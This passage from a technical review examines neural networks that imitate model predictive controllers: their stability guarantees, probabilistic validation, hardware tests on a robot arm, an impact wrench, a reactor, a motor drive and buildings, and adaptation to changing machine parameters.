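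This could avoid the need to verify in advance that the cost condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem holds at every state. The controller could check at each step whether its gap is below $\eta d^2 + \beta$ and call the solver if it isn't. The condition would then hold at every state the system visits, which is all the proof requires. But this works well only for convex problems, such as linear systems whose dynamics change predictably over time. In a nonconvex problem, computing $D(\mu)$ can be as hard as solving the original problem, and even the best multipliers may leave a large gap.

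Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli also bound how often the backup is needed, by choosing the number of training problems in advance. For a weighted sum of 100 fixed functions, about 23,000 solved problems keep the failure rate of the primal policy below 1% with 99.9999% confidence. A neural network needs far more, because the formula has to cover every network that training could produce. One the size of the tank network would need more than 100 million. It takes much less work to train the network in the usual way and then test it on new states, where 1,375 draws without a failure give the same assurance. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier paper of theirs that verifies its networks by sampling after training.

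### Stability from a learned value function

Milios and colleagues prove a related result for their controller, which returns only the first input and whose training loss is the stage cost plus the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that this estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_V$, and that the controller's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most $\varepsilon_\pi$. Then

$$V(x^+) \le V(x) - \ell(x,u) + 2\varepsilon_V + \varepsilon_\pi ,$$

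where $V$ is the true value function. The sum of the errors acts like $\beta$ in the theorem of Wang and colleagues, and the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target that shrinks with the errors.

Both error bounds have to hold at every feasible state, and the theorem assumes that the controller keeps the system in the feasible set. Milios and colleagues tested a robot with a disc-shaped obstacle and estimated the bounds as the largest errors at the 3,262 states in their data. They found 93.7 for the value estimate and 144.1 for the controller, so the error term is about 330. The stage cost never exceeds 8 in the region they sampled, so with these numbers the inequality doesn't show that the value function ever falls. The largest errors may be inside the obstacle, where penalties make the costs very high, and separate bounds for the states outside it might give a more useful result.

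They also prove that the learned controller approaches an optimal one as the number of training states grows, provided a continuous optimal control law exists. In their own test, a robot has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other, so such a law probably doesn't exist and more data might not close the gap.

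## Do the results hold on real machines?

Most of the results so far come from simulations in which the next state is exactly what the model predicts. On a real machine, the model is slightly wrong, the controller works from an estimate of the state, each input arrives some time after the measurement, and parts wear out. These problems have nothing to do with learning. In the scalar example, they would defeat a perfect solver too:

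| Difference from the model | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The state grows by a factor of 2.01 per step instead of 2 | Full braking can hold only states up to 0.990 |
| The sensor reads 0.985 when the state is 0.995 | An input of −0.97 looks safe but leads to 1.02 |
| No input arrives for one step | Any state above 0.5 leaves the feasible set |
| The largest possible input falls from 1 to 0.95 through wear | Full braking can hold only states up to 0.95 |

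A guarantee can cover such effects only if the designer knows how large they can become, which usually requires measuring them on the machine.

### A robot arm with one budget for two errors

An early hardware test comes from Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*. They designed a solver with margins for a total disturbance $\bar w$ and divided this budget between the model and the network:

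$$\bar w_{\text{network}} = \bar w - \bar w_{\text{model}} .$$

They measured the model's share of the error budget by moving a KUKA arm and comparing its motion with the model's predictions. For a solver that acts every 400 ms, the largest deviation was 0.06 (in radians or radians per second), and they allowed 0.1 as a precaution. They checked the network's share by computing the next state under the network's input and under the solver's, and required the two states to differ by no more than $\bar w_{\text{network}}$. An input error that hardly changes the arm's next state therefore uses little of the budget.

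The network had about 5 million weights and was trained on about 50 million solved problems, but it met this condition at only about 90% of the sampled points. A trajectory passes only if every point on it meets the condition, so Nubert and colleagues did not claim a high-probability guarantee for whole trajectories.

On the real arm, the network responded within 1 to 40 ms, whereas the solver took 400 to 800 ms. The network sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, mainly because a strong feedback term added to its output amplified the measurement noise. The error budget covered model and network errors, but not sensor errors. In thousands of runs with the solver, the arm never came close to an obstacle. This doesn't show that the network can avoid obstacles, because it learned a simpler problem in which the arm only had to avoid hitting itself.

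### The impact wrench

An impact wrench tightens bolts with a rapid series of blows. A motor turns a spindle, which drives a heavy hammer by means of steel balls in V-shaped grooves. When the hammer strikes the anvil, the hammer stops but the spindle keeps turning, so the balls push the hammer back against a spring. The spring then drives the hammer forward for the next blow, about 27 ms after the last. If the hammer slides back more than 0.012 m, it hits the end of the groove, and the resulting vibrations can harm both the operator and the tool.

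In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues designed an MPC controller that keeps the hammer away from the groove ends and times each blow so that hammer and anvil meet squarely. The controller has to set a new motor torque every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the IPOPT solver took 115.9 ms on average, enough time for four blows, and up to 326 ms. The neural network that imitates the controller took 0.24 ms on average and 1.64 ms at most. The maximum exceeds the 1 ms deadline, but the network does the same arithmetic every time, so the delay probably came from other work on the computer. In the hardware test, a microcontroller ran the network at the required 1 kHz, together with a filter that estimates the state from two angle sensors.

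The exact MPC controller would not have had the textbook guarantee either. It enforces the hammer limit only through a penalty, so the limit can be exceeded, and it has no margins for errors. Its model includes a correction learned from measurements but covers only the motion between blows, because nobody knows in advance how strongly the hammer will rebound.

Benazet and colleagues validated the network on 35,000 simulated trajectories. The network has two outputs, the torque and the length of the time steps in the plan. A trajectory failed if either output was ever off by 2% or more of its range. The network passed on 97.99% of the trajectories, enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the true rate is at least 97.1%, above the required 97%.

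The mean torque error of 0.093% leaves out the trajectories that failed. If the error on those averaged 10%, for example, the mean over all 35,000 would be 0.29%. The paper doesn't report how large the errors became, where the failed trajectories started, or whether the hammer reached the end of the groove. Unlike the tolerance of Hertneck and colleagues, the 2% threshold isn't derived from margins in the solver, so even a trajectory that passes could break the limit.

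In a separate simulation of 40 consecutive blows, the network and the exact solver both stayed within the hammer limit, while the tool's ordinary speed controller broke it repeatedly. This is good evidence that the network improves on the speed controller, but 40 blows are too few to detect rare failures, since a wrench delivers that many in about a second of use.

Benazet and colleagues switched the real tool from the speed controller to the network during operation and recorded one more second, or about 37 blows. The blows became much more regular, but the angle between hammer and spindle at impact settled at about 0.16 rad instead of the intended 0.2, probably because the model still differed from the tool. The hammer stayed within 0.012 m under the network, but it had also done so under the speed controller, because the resistance was only moderate. The test therefore shows that the network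 runs on the tool and regulates the blows better than the speed controller, but not that it prevents violations under heavy load.

### Solvers also run late and use wrong models

A fair comparison must test the solver under the same conditions as the network. The recursive-feasibility proof assumes that a plan meeting every constraint is ready when the next input is due. On the wrench, the average solve would finish more than 100 cycles late. Stopping the solver early doesn't fix this by itself, because many solvers meet the constraints only after they converge.

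Some solvers avoid this problem. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (Amiri and Hosseinzadeh, 2025) describes a method for linear systems that starts from the shifted previous plan and keeps every intermediate plan feasible, so the controller can stop it at any time. The original proof assumed that the plan changes continuously, but a computer changes it in steps, and a large step can cross a limit. The method therefore adjusts the step size at each iteration. If it hasn't converged in time, the controller applies the shifted plan.

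For nonlinear systems, *Inherently robust suboptimal MPC for autonomous racing with anytime feasible SQP* (2024) proves that the problem stays feasible through a limited number of consecutive solver failures if the controller shifts the old plan each time. The system then also stays within its limits when there are no disturbances. Disturbances can cause violations, whose size is at most proportional to the disturbance.

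A solver that finishes on time can still break the limits if its model is wrong. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, ran MPC on a Siemens industrial controller, which was connected to a PC that simulated a chemical reactor. The reactor was nonlinear and its feed temperature fluctuated, but the solver used a fixed linear model. They then gave the solver stricter limits on temperature, concentration and production rate:

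| Margins | Runs without a violation, out of 1,156 | Runs without a violation, out of 1,000 new ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Production rate only | 98.1% | 97.6% |
| All three | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| All three, larger for temperature | 99.8% | 99.9% |

MPC alone, without a network or margins, broke a limit in 3% to 4% of runs. Tripling the penalty for violations barely changed these figures, but with all three margins in place, it raised the certified number of solver iterations from 246 to 740. Large margins, however, can make some targets unreachable.

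These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2% figure for the wrench, which counts deviations from the solver rather than constraint violations. But they show that even a network that copied its solver perfectly could violate constraints on a real plant.

### Motor drives and buildings

Li, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Industrial Application*, tested a neural controller on a 3 kW electric motor with a commercial Danfoss drive. The controller sets two voltages every 100 microseconds. It learned by minimising the control objective through a model of the motor, without using solutions from a solver, and the deployed network has only 92 weights and biases. It runs in 3.5 microseconds, 79% less time than the MPC controller they compared it with.

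Li and colleagues made that MPC controller fast by working out the formula for the optimal voltages in advance. The formula ignores the voltage and current limits, so the hardware comparison measures speed and tracking but not constraint satisfaction. They then tested a wrong model by giving both controllers an inductance 20% above the motor's. The network's response to a change in the target current took about 1.7 ms instead of 1.3 ms, and MPC slowed by a similar amount. Both remained stable.

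The limits, 325 V and 10 A, were tested only in computation. The network broke neither limit on 8,000 training samples or 2,000 new ones, although its voltages differed from those of a constrained solver by about 4% of the voltage limit on average. When the speed range was extended 20% beyond the training data, the network broke a limit on two of 3,000 samples (about 0.07%). Each sample covers one voltage command and the current predicted from it, so these tests don't cover a run in which errors build up.

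In buildings, a constraint violation usually means an uncomfortable room, and designers often allow for some violations. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes an earlier test in a campus building, which used a predictive controller rather than a neural network imitating one. The controller held the average violation rate at 5% and used 20.5% less energy than the building's default controller. Where occasional violations are acceptable, a measured violation rate may be more useful to the operator than a proof that depends on an uncertain model of the building.

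### When the machine changes

When the load gets heavier or a limit changes, the designer only has to change a number in a solver's model, but a network trained on solutions to the old problem has to be retrained on new solutions and validated again.

Solving the MPC problems to generate training data usually takes most of the computing time. Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe (2024), in *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC*, needed over 12,000 processor-core hours to generate data for a pendulum on a cart, but only four hours to train the networks. For the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that balances with a reaction wheel, the data took 86,000 core hours, or nearly ten years on a single core. Hose, Brunzema and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization*, see this computing time as one reason such controllers are rare on fast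 robots. Once trained, however, the network is much faster than the solver. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports that the network runs on the robot in under 0.3 ms, while the solver takes several hundred milliseconds on a desktop processor.

To avoid retraining, Hose, Gräfe and Trimpe train a second network to predict how the solver's input changes with the model's parameters, such as masses and friction. If $\theta_0$ are the parameters used in training and $\theta$ are those of the actual machine, the controller applies

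$$u = \hat u(x) + \hat S(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\hat u$ is the original network and $\hat S$ the second one. In the scalar example, suppose the growth factor rises from 2 to 2.1. The solver's law near the target changes from $-2x$ to $-2.1x$. Its derivative with respect to the growth factor is $-x$, so the correction $-0.1x$ is exactly right. At $x = 0.49$, however, the formula gives $-1.029$, which breaks the input limit, while the solver would return $-1$. The correction is reliable only while the same constraints stay active, and the stability theorem assumes this. The theorem also requires the parameter change to be small enough for the total error to stay within the solver's tolerance.

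The experiments used two real pendulums mounted on carts. The same voltage pushes one cart nearly four times as hard as the other. The original network could not swing up either pendulum, but the corrected network swung up both when it used each machine's measured parameters. When it used the other machine's parameters on one of them, either the pendulum kept spinning or the cart exceeded its position limits. The method therefore avoids retraining, but its safety depends on knowing the machine's parameters.

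Hose, Brunzema and colleagues find the parameters by experiment, using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of past trials and uses it to choose the parameters for the next one. Within 20 trials, or 10 to 15 minutes, this improved control of both the pendulum and the Mini Wheelbot, which has eleven parameters to tune. A trial in which the cart breaks its limits scores zero, so the search uses violations to guide later trials but doesn't rule them out. The method also assumes that the parameters stay constant and doesn't yet handle wear.

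Another option is to make the changing parameters inputs to the network, as *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025) does for a diabetes controller whose objective and constraints adapt over time. The network needs no retraining when the parameters change, but the training data must cover every combination of states and parameters. If a coverage certificate needs ten values of each parameter, two extra parameters multiply the number of solver calls by 100.

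*Robust Neural Policy Distillation of Long-Horizon FCS-MPC for Flying-Capacitor Three-Level Boost Converters* (2026) randomly varies a power converter's parameters while the solver generates training data. A network that can't observe the parameters then learns a compromise between the solver's different answers. This may suit a machine that ages slowly, because nobody has to measure the wear. The validation also has to sample parameters at random from the whole range expected during the machine's life, and its result no longer applies once wear takes the machine outside that range.
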